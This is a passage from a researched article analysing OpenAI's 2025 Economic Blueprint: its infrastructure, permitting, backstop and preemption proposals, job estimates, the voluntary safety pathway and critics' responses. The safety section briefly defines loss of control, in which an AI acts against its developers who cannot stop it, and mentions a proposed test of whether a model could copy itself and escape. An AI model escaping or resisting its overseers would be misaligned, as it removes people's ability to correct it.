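# OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 and its national-competitiveness policy agenda

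## What the Blueprint is, where it came from and how it was launched

*AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint*, or the Blueprint for short, is a 15-page set of policy proposals for keeping the United States ahead of China in artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president of global affairs, signed the foreword, which describes the Blueprint as a "living document" that OpenAI would keep updating.

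The Blueprint has three parts. "Competitiveness and Security" calls on the federal government to support and work with the companies that build the most advanced models by sharing intelligence about threats, letting them export to allies, and finding an alternative to the growing number of state rules. "Rules of the Road" deals with child safety, labels that show where AI-generated pictures and sound come from, and users' control over their tools and data. Most of its items are steps OpenAI thinks companies should take voluntarily. "Infrastructure as Destiny" has the longest list of requests and the most expensive ones, including power plants, transmission lines and public money for private projects.

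A *frontier model*, in OpenAI's usage here, is one of the most advanced large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text), as measured by capability benchmarks. The definition is comparative and sets no threshold of size or risk, so a model stops qualifying once rivals overtake it, however dangerous it is. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. *Preemption* is the American legal term for federal law or policy displacing state rules on the same matter.

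*Democratic AI* is OpenAI's phrase for AI that rests on a free market, on the freedom of developers and users to direct their tools as long as they follow common standards, and on preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. The definition does not include elections or any public say over what AI companies build. OpenAI uses "democratic" more to draw a contrast with China than to describe a way of making decisions.

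### The central argument

Put in order, the reasoning in the Blueprint goes roughly like this:

1. AI will bring great prosperity, and it is too powerful a technology to leave to autocrats.
2. Chips, data, energy and talent decide who leads in it.
3. The United States can win this race, but demand for compute and energy already far outstrips supply.
4. Investors around the world have money waiting for AI projects, an estimated $175 billion. Whatever the United States fails to attract will go to projects with Chinese backing and extend the influence of the Chinese Communist Party.
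5. The government should therefore clear the way for American AI companies, with faster permits, public support for infrastructure and one set of rules for the whole country.

Step 4 creates most of the argument's urgency but has the least support. OpenAI offers no evidence that investors who find no American project would turn to a Chinese one. They could build in Europe or the Gulf, or invest in something other than data centres. On copyright, OpenAI again presents a gain for other countries as the only alternative to its preferred policy. It argues that if the United States does not let developers train on publicly available material, developers elsewhere will do so anyway and other economies will benefit.

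The last step also combines two different requests, since approving power lines faster and displacing state AI laws both count as clearing the way. A reader could accept every step up to the fifth and want only the faster approvals. OpenAI answers that predictable national rules attract investment, and that American leadership reinforces itself: the more the United States leads, the more widely people will use AI and the more they will trust it. The Blueprint contains no data to support this hope about how trust works.

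### The car and the red flag

In the foreword, Lehane tells a story about cars to show what clearing the way looks like. Europeans invented the automobile, but Britain stunted its own industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a flag to walk ahead of any car and limited cars to four miles an hour. American cities, by contrast, favoured cars over horses, states invested in better roads, and the federal government built a national highway system, so the United States became the centre of the world's car industry. OpenAI argues that Washington helped the young car industry partly by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules" and should now do the same for frontier models.

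The act was real, and the details are correct but incomplete. The Locomotive Act of 1865 set a limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and the person carrying the red flag had to walk at least sixty yards in front and help horses get past. But Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, heavy machines that hauled loads along the roads. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886. By then, an act of 1878 had removed the national requirement for a red flag, though someone still had to walk ahead. In 1896 Parliament dropped the walker requirement for light vehicles and raised their limit to 14 miles an hour.

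The old rules applied to the first British motorists for a few years, and they may well have discouraged some early builders. But they cannot explain much of what came afterwards. Ford's Model T went on sale in 1908, twelve years after Britain changed its law.

The dates also fit the American half of the analogy poorly. Modest federal aid for roads began in 1916, but Congress did not fund the interstate system until 1956, when American firms had led the industry for decades. States still license drivers and set speed limits. Washington did override the states on vehicle safety, through the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which imposed binding federal standards on manufacturers. That is an awkward precedent for OpenAI, which wants preemption in return for voluntary testing. The analogy still supports a weaker but reasonable lesson, that rules lawmakers write for one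 machine can hinder the next.

### Origins in 2024

Most of the Blueprint's third part was some months old by January 2025. *Infrastructure is Destiny*, an OpenAI paper of October 2024, made the economic case for large data centres and gave the third part its title. On 13 November 2024, eight days after the presidential election, Lehane presented a fuller "blueprint for AI infrastructure" at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio, that plan already included AI economic zones, an alliance to compete with China and a transmission programme on the scale of the 1956 highway act.

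The transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), contains nearly the whole argument. Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House who had joined OpenAI from Airbnb that August, told the audience that the world would run on either democratic or autocratic AI. He described a "compute gap" as the way to judge who was ahead, and said the United States was winning but could not count on its lead. As precedents he cited the car industry, the Tennessee Valley Authority (the federal power project of the 1930s), the interstate highways and the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

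In November, Lehane listed the decisive resources as chips, data and energy. The Blueprint added talent. When someone from the Air Force asked at CSIS about bringing in skilled people from abroad, Lehane spoke warmly of adapting the H-1B visa, which admits skilled foreign workers, to draw them to regions with new data centres. The Blueprint contains no proposal on visas, and its discussion of talent concerns training people already in the country.

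When a Politico reporter asked which people around Trump OpenAI was talking to, Lehane named nobody but said that he and his colleagues had spent time with both parties, including people in the president-elect's circle. In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) credits the money to OpenAI, but the Associated Press report beneath it calls it a personal donation, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed. *OpenAI Emphasizes China Competition in Pitch to a New Washington*, a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives, reports that the company also hired the lobbying firm of Jeff Miller, whom Trump's circle knew well.

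The Blueprint's infrastructure programme predates its new audience, so the document was not simply written for Trump. According to the same Bloomberg story, OpenAI had spent the previous year pressing the Biden administration for help with data centres and energy. The January Blueprint expanded the November plan with material on security and rules, including the request for preemption.

### The launch, and DeepSeek

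Alongside the Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) announced a gathering in Washington on 30 January and an initiative called Innovating for America, which would "engage states across the country" so that AI's benefits reached people everywhere. Lehane told Bloomberg that events would follow in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Alabama, and that a new AI project would be announced at each. Nover (2025), writing for GZERO Media the day after the release, also listed New York.

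On 21 January, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, a data-centre venture with a promised $500 billion in funding. Then, before the gathering, the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, became the most downloaded free app in the American App Store and, as Michigan Public (2025) put it, "shocked investors". DeepSeek's model seemed to come close to the best American ones at a much lower cost, and American technology shares fell sharply.

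The event, titled "Building to Win: AI Economics" according to Newsio (2025), took place in a rented office near Capitol Hill. Attendees included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser. Altman announced an agreement to supply the US National Laboratories with OpenAI's reasoning models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft would put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories could use it too. As many as 15,000 scientists might get access, for work that included the security of nuclear weapons. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was also due to give an off-the-record demonstration of coming products, the first time the company had previewed new technology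 for US officials before release.

DeepSeek's strong model supported OpenAI's case by making the race with China look real, and Altman called it a reminder of "serious competition" that democratic values had to win. But it also weakened the case, because a Chinese firm getting so far so cheaply made it less obvious that the winner would be whoever had the most compute. When guests asked about this, Altman said that staying ahead still required expensive computing infrastructure, and nobody in the room objected.

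That position is reasonably defensible, since a company that learns DeepSeek's methods and also has more chips should still end up with the better model. But by that reasoning, chips matter because they multiply the benefit of good methods, and a country cannot secure its lead by building data centres alone.

Gregory Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, thought both parties in Washington would listen to OpenAI as long as it could show that it was contributing to American leadership. He was judging OpenAI's access to policymakers more than the quality of its proposals. CSIS was not a complete outsider, since its host had thanked Lehane in November for what he hoped would be a partnership on AI's energy needs.

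Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, also attended and came away irritated. On his Substack he called the demonstration "wholly unimpressive" and said other labs seemed to have already shown the same technology. He also wrote that great engineers do not necessarily have useful thoughts about political economy, labour markets, education or the reform of government, which are the subjects of much of the Blueprint. Cass was writing from the side of politics that OpenAI had most reason to win over.

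### What came of the state events

Events matching Lehane's plan took place in two of the states within about ten weeks of the launch. Neither Pluribus News' *Shapiro highlights ChatGPT pilot project success* nor WFAE's *NC state government turns to ChatGPT* (2025) mentions Innovating for America by name, so the evidence for a connection is the places, the timing and the presence of OpenAI executives on stage. It is unclear whether an Alabama event took place.

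Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro and Lehane presented the results of a trial of ChatGPT by 175 employees from 14 state agencies at Carnegie Mellon University on 21 March 2025. Pennsylvania Government's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* (2025) reports that participants estimated they saved 95 minutes a day while using it, which matches the "nearly eight hours" a week that Pluribus News quotes. Shapiro also pointed to an IT team that had cut 93 policies to 34, and promised a second phase from June. The head of a union with 20,000 state and local government workers said that members were interested but worried about privacy and their jobs, and Shapiro signed a letter giving unionised employees a part in what came next. The trial had begun in January 2024, a year before the Blueprint, so only the second phase was new.

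North Carolina's new project was a free 12-week trial of ChatGPT, which the state treasurer, Brad Briner, announced on 27 March. His office would use it for work such as summarising reports, spotting warning signs in local governments' audits and searching for the owners of unclaimed property, of which the office held $1.4 billion. Briner promised WFAE's audience a "bright red line" around private data, and N.C. Department of State Treasurer's *NC Department of State Treasurer and Open AI Announce AI Pilot* (2025) says the trial would use publicly available data.

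A year later, the department was training staff and introducing AI throughout. In the N.C. Department of State Treasurer's *Department of State Treasurer Announces Extensive Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Briner credits the trial with productivity gains of "up to 10%", a best-case figure from two teams. After the trial, the department tested several companies' AI systems before the wider rollout, so the free trial gave OpenAI an introduction but did not guarantee it the business.

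### The February 2025 update

OpenAI revised the Blueprint once in the weeks after the launch, on 20 February 2025. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) keeps the original text almost word for word and adds the heading "Advancing AI Education". It expands only the call for a national AI education strategy, which in January had been one sentence with no mechanism for carrying it out.

The update adds three proposals. Congress would expand 529 plans, the tax-favoured accounts American families use to save for education, to cover training for AI researchers and for trades in the AI supply chain, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians. Federal or state governments would give companies in that supply chain incentives to work through a coordinating organisation, which would find out what workers they need and build training programmes with unions, community colleges and trade associations.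 States and school districts would simplify how schools buy AI tools, to get them into lessons sooner. The first two proposals address a worker shortage that could slow data centre construction. The third would also help companies that sell AI to schools, including OpenAI.

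## What it asks for at home: power, permits, chips and public money

Most of the Blueprint's domestic requests concern electricity. A gigawatt is roughly enough to run a small American city, and OpenAI was planning campuses that would draw five. The power plants and transmission lines to supply them can take a decade to approve and build. OpenAI wants the government to shorten that wait and take on some of the financial risk.

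### Zones, power lines and reactors

AI economic zones are areas where local, state and federal governments agree with industry to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, including the solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors that power it. OpenAI does not specify which permits it means, or what would happen if an environmental review needed more time. OpenAI (2024) was slightly more concrete in its November plan, in which the zones would give states incentives to approve projects faster. That plan also mentioned restarting idle reactors.

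The National AI Infrastructure Highway would connect regional power grids and communications networks. OpenAI also asks for "dramatically increased" federal spending on transmission and faster approval of new lines. The grid does need more transmission. In November, OpenAI cited estimates that about 700 gigawatts of solar power, 400 of storage and more than 200 of wind were waiting for connections. But developers abandon many queued projects for other reasons, so more lines would not deliver all of that capacity.

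The November plan called this idea the National Transmission Highway Act and included gas pipelines and a framework for radio spectrum. The Blueprint drops both, along with the call for an act of Congress. According to The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support*, OpenAI soon asked the Trump administration for a National Transmission Highway Act that included pipelines, in its 2025 comments on federal AI policy.

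The Blueprint names fission and fusion as new energy sources but proposes no programme or budget for them. The November plan had proposed using the Navy's experience of running about 100 small reactors to help build civilian ones. OpenAI left this idea out in January without explanation. The omission may not matter much, because naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium and were not designed to produce cheap electricity.

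OpenAI lists chips first among the resources it says will decide the AI race, and the Blueprint calls for the infrastructure to produce enough of them. But none of its proposals deals specifically with making chips. The closest is a compact with allies that would ease access to supply chains in general.

### Compute for universities and scientists

The Blueprint suggests "requiring AI companies" like OpenAI "to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities". The universities would train local workers and set up research labs suited to local industries. Labs in Kansas could specialise in farming, and those in Texas or Pennsylvania in power production.

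The November version was narrower but easier to enforce, because a state that subsidised a project could demand a share of the new compute in return. The January version drops the link to subsidies and does not specify who would impose the requirement or how much compute is "meaningful".

OpenAI also supports funding a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for scientists and educators. The National Science Foundation had been running a pilot since January 2024. The Blueprint doesn't give a funding figure, but a federal task force had put the cost of the full version at $2.6 billion over six years.

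Finally, the government would digitise records that exist only on paper so that developers could use them. In exchange, developers "could work with government" on insights for better policy. The New Republic singled out this offer, which OpenAI repeated in its 2025 comments, to argue that AI executives are precise about what they want and vague about what they will give. The criticism is fair on this item, because the proposal gives the government a specific task without committing developers to anything.

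### How a federal backstop works

OpenAI argues that private markets alone may not pay for all the infrastructure AI needs, so the Blueprint proposes "federal backstops for high-value AI public works". It names two tools. An *offtake purchase commitment* is a promise to buy what a project produces, usually at an agreed price and before construction. A *credit enhancement* makes a loan safer for the lender, for example through a government guarantee to repay it if the borrower cannot.

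Suppose a company wants to build a $1 billion power plant that will produce 2 million megawatt-hours a year and must sell each one for $60 to cover its costs. (These numbers are invented.) Lenders worry that the price will drop to $40, so they refuse to finance the plant. The government then promises to buy all the power at $60 for 15 years, and the lenders agree. If the market price does drop to $40, the government resells the power at a loss of $40 million a year. If the price rises to $70, the government makes $20 million a year.

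If the government guarantees the loan instead, the company can borrow the $1 billion at 6% rather than 9%, saving $30 million in interest in the first year. The guarantee costs the government nothing unless the company fails. If it fails and the plant sells for $600 million, taxpayers owe the lenders the other $400 million.

Either tool can be sensible policy for a plant that will serve the public for decades. But a plain guarantee makes taxpayers cover much of any loss while shareholders keep the profits, so governments often charge a fee or take a stake. The Blueprint mentions neither a fee nor a stake. It would have industry follow the government's rules in return for support, and it would treat the results as "strategic national assets", but it does not propose public ownership.

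The backstops had also widened in scope, from expensive energy projects in November to "AI infrastructure" in January. The January wording can cover data centres too, although its example is new energy sources.

### The $175 billion

OpenAI's claim that an estimated $175 billion is waiting for AI projects comes from its *Infrastructure is Destiny*, dated September 2024 on the cover. That document describes the money as being in "global infrastructure funds". According to a footnote, OpenAI added up infrastructure funds in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. Its search criteria did not include AI or data centres.

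The Blueprint recast this as money "awaiting investment in AI projects". By May 2025, in response to a Department of Energy request for ideas, OpenAI (2025) was describing "hundreds of billions of dollars" waiting for AI infrastructure. The page announcing the response gave no source for the figure.

Some of these funds could well go into AI, since data centres need power plants and fibre-optic cables. But $175 billion is small next to OpenAI's ambitions, as it would not pay for two large campuses at the same paper's estimate of $100 billion each.

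### 48,279 jobs in Texas

The same paper supplies the economic case for building. OpenAI and outside experts modelled one 5-gigawatt data centre with 2 million AI chips, $100 billion of investment and $40 billion of annual revenue, and estimated its effects in twelve states. These are the job figures for Texas:

| Source of jobs | Construction | Operation, per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The data centre itself | 14,000 | 4,000 |
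| Business purchases | 8,378 | 27,933 |
| Workers' spending | 21,962 | 16,346 |
| Total "created/supported" | 44,340 | 48,279 |

The figure of 4,000 permanent staff is based on an assumption of 80 employees per 100 megawatts. The model adds about eleven jobs elsewhere in Texas for each of these positions.

The estimate of those extra jobs comes from an *input-output model*, which starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other. Suppose each local firm spends 40 cents of every dollar it receives on purchases from other local firms. Then each dollar the data centre spends locally leads to 1 + 0.40 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, of local sales. For many industries, the formula is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is the new demand, A holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix and x is the total output. Multiplying output by the usual number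 of jobs per dollar gives the number of jobs. OpenAI used a commercial model from IMPLAN with data for 2022.

A standard model of this kind assumes that every industry can grow in fixed proportions, at constant prices, with workers available for the new jobs. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for the data centre, the model counts a new job but not the delay to the hospital. It also omits any rise in other customers' electricity bills and what a state could have done with the taxes it waived. OpenAI nevertheless labels the operating figures "net new jobs".

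The assumption about workers looks especially weak for a building boom. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane (2025) estimated that OpenAI's own plans would need the equivalent of 20% of the country's existing skilled-trades workforce over five years.

OpenAI calls its estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. It also excluded computers, networking equipment and software from the investment figures, which was reasonable because the most advanced chips come mostly from East Asia. But these exclusions do little to support the table's largest number, the 27,933 jobs from business purchases.

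That number is based on running costs of $27.97 billion a year, which OpenAI took from an internal analysis and did not itemise. Even at full power all year, the campus would use about 44 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $2.6 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. If much of the remaining $25 billion goes to replacing imported chips, it will support few jobs in Texas.

The estimate of $20.4 billion a year in extra Texas GDP needs similar care. Only about a fifth of it is labour income, and much of the rest is profit, which goes to owners who may live outside Texas. A state considering a tax break would do better to start from the 4,000 permanent jobs, at $25 million of investment each, and ask for evidence of the other jobs.

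### What Washington did in July 2025

Trump gave OpenAI much of what it wanted on permits. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy whose infrastructure chapter covers faster permits, a bigger grid, American chip factories and training for workers. The plan overlaps heavily with the Blueprint, but this does not prove that OpenAI influenced it. Much of the industry wanted the same things, and Joe Biden had signed an order on AI infrastructure the day after the Blueprint came out.

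Trump revoked Biden's order and signed a new one on the day the plan was released. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories they depend on. It directs agencies to find more types of project that can skip a full environmental review, and to offer federal land. It lists gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other power sources that can run on demand, but not solar or wind, the first two examples in OpenAI's description of its zones.

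The order also directs the commerce secretary to launch a financial support initiative that "could include loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements". The Blueprint proposes the same tools but calls them a backstop. However, the order provides no new money and makes everything in it subject to what Congress has appropriated.

The Department of Energy moved fairly quickly to open federal land, choosing four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By October it had asked companies for proposals at all but Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In May, OpenAI had requested simple leases and deadlines for reviews, though it was not yet sure that building on public land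 would be faster.

### Bigger requests in the autumn

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) finally made a specific proposal on chips. The government would expand loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips in bulk, which would give factories reliable customers and make the purchases cheaper to finance. OpenAI also wanted Washington to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise strategic orders, to get data centres scarce equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. In return, it offered to cut its data centres' electricity use when demand on the grid peaks, which is useful because utilities have to build enough capacity to meet peak demand.

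In a letter of 27 October, Lehane urged the White House to set a national target of adding 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference OpenAI called the "electron gap".

The gap in new power capacity is real, but it is a poor measure of the AI race because China's additions also supply its factories, homes and electric cars. A year earlier, OpenAI had cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that American data centre growth would require about 47 gigawatts of extra capacity through 2030. The proposed target was more than twice that every year, although the new capacity would also have to replace old plants and meet other demand.

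The letter's most valuable request was to expand a tax credit, the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress had created to bring chip factories back to the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives its rate as 35%. OpenAI wanted it to cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment as well. If all the spending on the $100 billion campus in OpenAI's model qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers of materials and grid parts.

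### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped the government would provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (quoted by BitDegree). Many people took this as a request for taxpayers to insure OpenAI's spending. Within hours Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

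David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that the country had at least five major companies making frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Altman then posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He made an exception for guarantees that OpenAI had discussed to help build chip factories in the United States.

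OpenAI had used the word "backstop" in print for a year before Friar did, so her choice of word was not a slip. The Blueprint defines it much as she did, as government support that makes private financing possible. Altman's denial is consistent with the Blueprint only if the Blueprint is read narrowly, as proposing support for power plants and other shared infrastructure but never for OpenAI's own buildings. The denial is harder to reconcile with *Electrons Are Destiny*, in which OpenAI had asked two months earlier for guarantees on AI companies' purchases of chips, the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

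Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements about possible U.S. gov't AI* (2025) pointed out that the company was still seeking the tax credit after the denial, and Altman publicly repeated that request the next day. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit pays out whether or not the project succeeds, so it could easily be the worse deal for taxpayers.

Officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Yet Trump's July order had already invited loan guarantees and offtake agreements for data centres. The two positions are compatible if the government means to support new projects but not to rescue failing companies. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a guarantee on a project pays out when the project is failing.

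Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, suggested in a letter of 18 November that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to step in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She cited a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Warren described the tax request correctly, but also accused OpenAI of seeking grants and guarantees under the Defense Production Act to prop up its data centres. Lehane's letter had requested that aid for suppliers, which would help OpenAI only indirectly.

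On 7 November, Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that the comparison with banks fails because no technology company is too big to fail. That is probably right about the chatbot business, where customers can switch to a rival, but it is less reassuring about the lenders financing data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Local opposition and Lehane's answer

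Federal orders can speed up federal permits, but towns and counties decide on zoning, and states issue many environmental permits. The Blueprint's economic zones depend on state and local cooperation, much of which had disappeared by 2026.

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new data-centre bills in Congress and the state legislatures in a year. About 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions dealt with creating or increasing incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier count. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data-centre construction.

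On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expected this to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill in April (Quartz, 2026). In early December a stricter New York bill was heading to Hochul's desk, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported that many upstate residents and environmental advocates were urging her to sign it.

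Voters were just as hostile. On 3 November 2026, ten states held a total of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that all but one went against the data centres. In Texas, the site of OpenAI's flagship campus, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the exemption at a projected $3.3 billion.

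Lehane replied in an essay that Politico published the day before the vote. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, argues that data centres became "a proxy for concerns about affordability, corporate power, and communities losing control", partly by design. He warns Democratic presidential hopefuls not to endorse a moratorium. He writes that six months later the United States could lose its lead to China for lack of compute, and the pledge could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reports that OpenAI would also like people to call data centres "compute campuses", and that its analysts found likely Chinese influence operations blaming AI for higher electricity bills.

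Lehane is probably right that anger about AI in general adds to the opposition. But people living near these sites also object to the noise, the water use and the strain on the grid, and a new name will not fix those problems. Foreign accounts can spread a complaint about electricity bills whether or not it is true. The six-month scenario is a guess, and a pause on new permits would leave existing data centres running.

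Lehane also cites a poll in which 66% of voters support continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards. That figure does not measure support for building more data centres. When Bowling Green State University asked Ohioans about construction in an October poll, 71% favoured a temporary ban.

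## Rules for developers and the place of safety

OpenAI wants a good deal of public help with data centres, but the Blueprint proposes few binding rules for the companies that will train models in them. Under its main safety proposal, a company that works with federal agencies to test its models would be exempt from state rules on the same risks.

### The voluntary pathway

OpenAI describes the exchange in one paragraph. It would work like this:

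1. A company that develops large language models chooses to take part.
2. The company and national security agencies agree on evaluations, for example a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.
3. They test the model, with help from government experts who can see classified intelligence about threats.
4. They exchange information, which the company uses to improve its safeguards.
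5. In return, state rules on the types of risk those agencies handle no longer apply to the company.

OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test its models before release, so the main new element was the exemption.

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor to check its protections against bioweapons. A developer that joins the scheme can skip the audit, but one that stays out still has to pay for it. If the state also restricts what chatbots may say to children, both developers have to comply, because national security agencies do not handle that risk.

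If the tests show that Company A's model would be a real help to someone making a weapon, the proposal specifies no consequence. It sets no pass mark, doesn't require the company to fix the problem, and gives the agencies no power to delay or stop the release. Company A would apparently keep its exemption too. OpenAI does write that developers should be "held accountable" when they break common standards, but it doesn't say who should do this.

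The testing itself is a good idea, because the government knows things about weapons that no company can find out on its own, and companies may be more open with an agency that cannot punish them. But access to classified intelligence is already a decent reward for joining. The exemption would replace a legal duty with cooperation that a company could keep to a minimum.

### Which risks count

The dangers OpenAI names are misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states, industrial espionage, and models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It asks the government for threat briefings and for secure computers to run tests on. It also cites its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs.

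In all these cases, the danger comes from people who misuse or steal a model. OpenAI does not mention *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. It comes closest when it refers to "other risks" that grow as models become more powerful.

The omission is strange because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time tracked "model autonomy" as one of its four risk categories. The framework also barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored above "medium" in any category after safeguards, which was a stricter rule than any the company proposed for the industry.

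Sam Altman had called for much more regulation when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also called for independent audits and safety tests, and gave the example of a test for loss of control, which would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

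Other companies made the same shift. In its introduction to a March interview with Chris Lehane, Axios (2025) described an industry that had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

### Children, labels, users and copyright

The Blueprint's child-safety measures deal only with child sexual abuse material. The Blueprint recommends that companies support policies against making and distributing this material with AI, build in protections throughout development, take steps to stop outside developers from producing it with their models, and work with law enforcement. It does not address how a chatbot should treat a lonely or suicidal teenager. By June 2026 OpenAI had filled much of this gap with its public policy agenda, which supports enforceable rules on age checks, parental controls and responses to a crisis (OpenAI, 2026).

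*Provenance data* is information attached to a file that shows where it came from. OpenAI wants everyone who builds with AI to attach it to generated images, audio and video, using common standards such as those of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The recommendation does not cover text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces, and taking a screenshot of an image often removes the data. OpenAI offered this as advice to companies in January 2025, and the 2026 agenda supports making it a legal requirement.

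Users "should be responsible for impacts of how they work and create with AI", in exchange for their freedom to direct the tools. OpenAI compares them to drivers. It does not address the difficult question in practice, which is how a court should divide the blame when a user causes harm with a model that the developer could have made safer.

On copyright, OpenAI wants AI to be able to learn from "universal, publicly available information, just like humans do". This would include much copyrighted material, such as most of what newspapers publish online. The Blueprint proposes protecting creators from unauthorised digital replicas, such as a copy of a singer's voice. That protection would not cover a novelist whose books were used as training data, and the Blueprint does not propose paying authors or letting them opt out.

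American law may already allow much of this training. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about books, citing *fair use*, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But one of the judges warned that such copying would often be illegal, and suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026.

### Two critiques

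The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, found the rhetoric so cynical that he had trouble reading on, but he agreed with most of the concrete proposals. He welcomed the sharing of security information and the access to secure computers, and he was mostly content with the energy plans. He objected mainly to the voluntary pathway, which he called "a fully optional safe harbor", and he accused OpenAI of asking for "actively less than zero" federal regulation of safety.

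The phrase is accurate in that the scheme adds no federal duties and removes state ones, so the total number of binding rules falls. In January 2025, though, there were few state duties to remove. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, the most ambitious state bill on frontier models, four months earlier. The exemption would mostly have blocked laws that states had not yet written, and that may have been its purpose.

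Mowshowitz's reading of the child safety proposals is less convincing. He took them as effectively a ban on open-source image models, arguing that nobody knows how to publish such a model and prevent people from making abuse material with it. That is a real problem for OpenAI's position, but the Blueprint only calls on companies to "take steps", and elsewhere it supports a vibrant open-source community.

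Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, was friendlier. ARI's *Star-Spangled AI* describes the Blueprint as "one part policy and two parts politics" and as a pivot towards the incoming administration. ARI supported the AI economic zones, the measures against abuse material, and closer work between developers and the national security community. It also wanted OpenAI to oppose fake intimate images of adults, as the company's 2026 agenda does.

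The request for preemption, which OpenAI added only in January, shows the pivot most clearly. ARI overstates some of what OpenAI asks for. It writes that users would bear "primary liability" for harm, but OpenAI wants rules that apply to users "as well as" to those who build the technology. ARI also describes the request as "total preemption" of state safety regulation, but the exemption covers only the risks that national security agencies would handle. The exemption could still be wide, because OpenAI does not list those risks.

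### The case for one national standard

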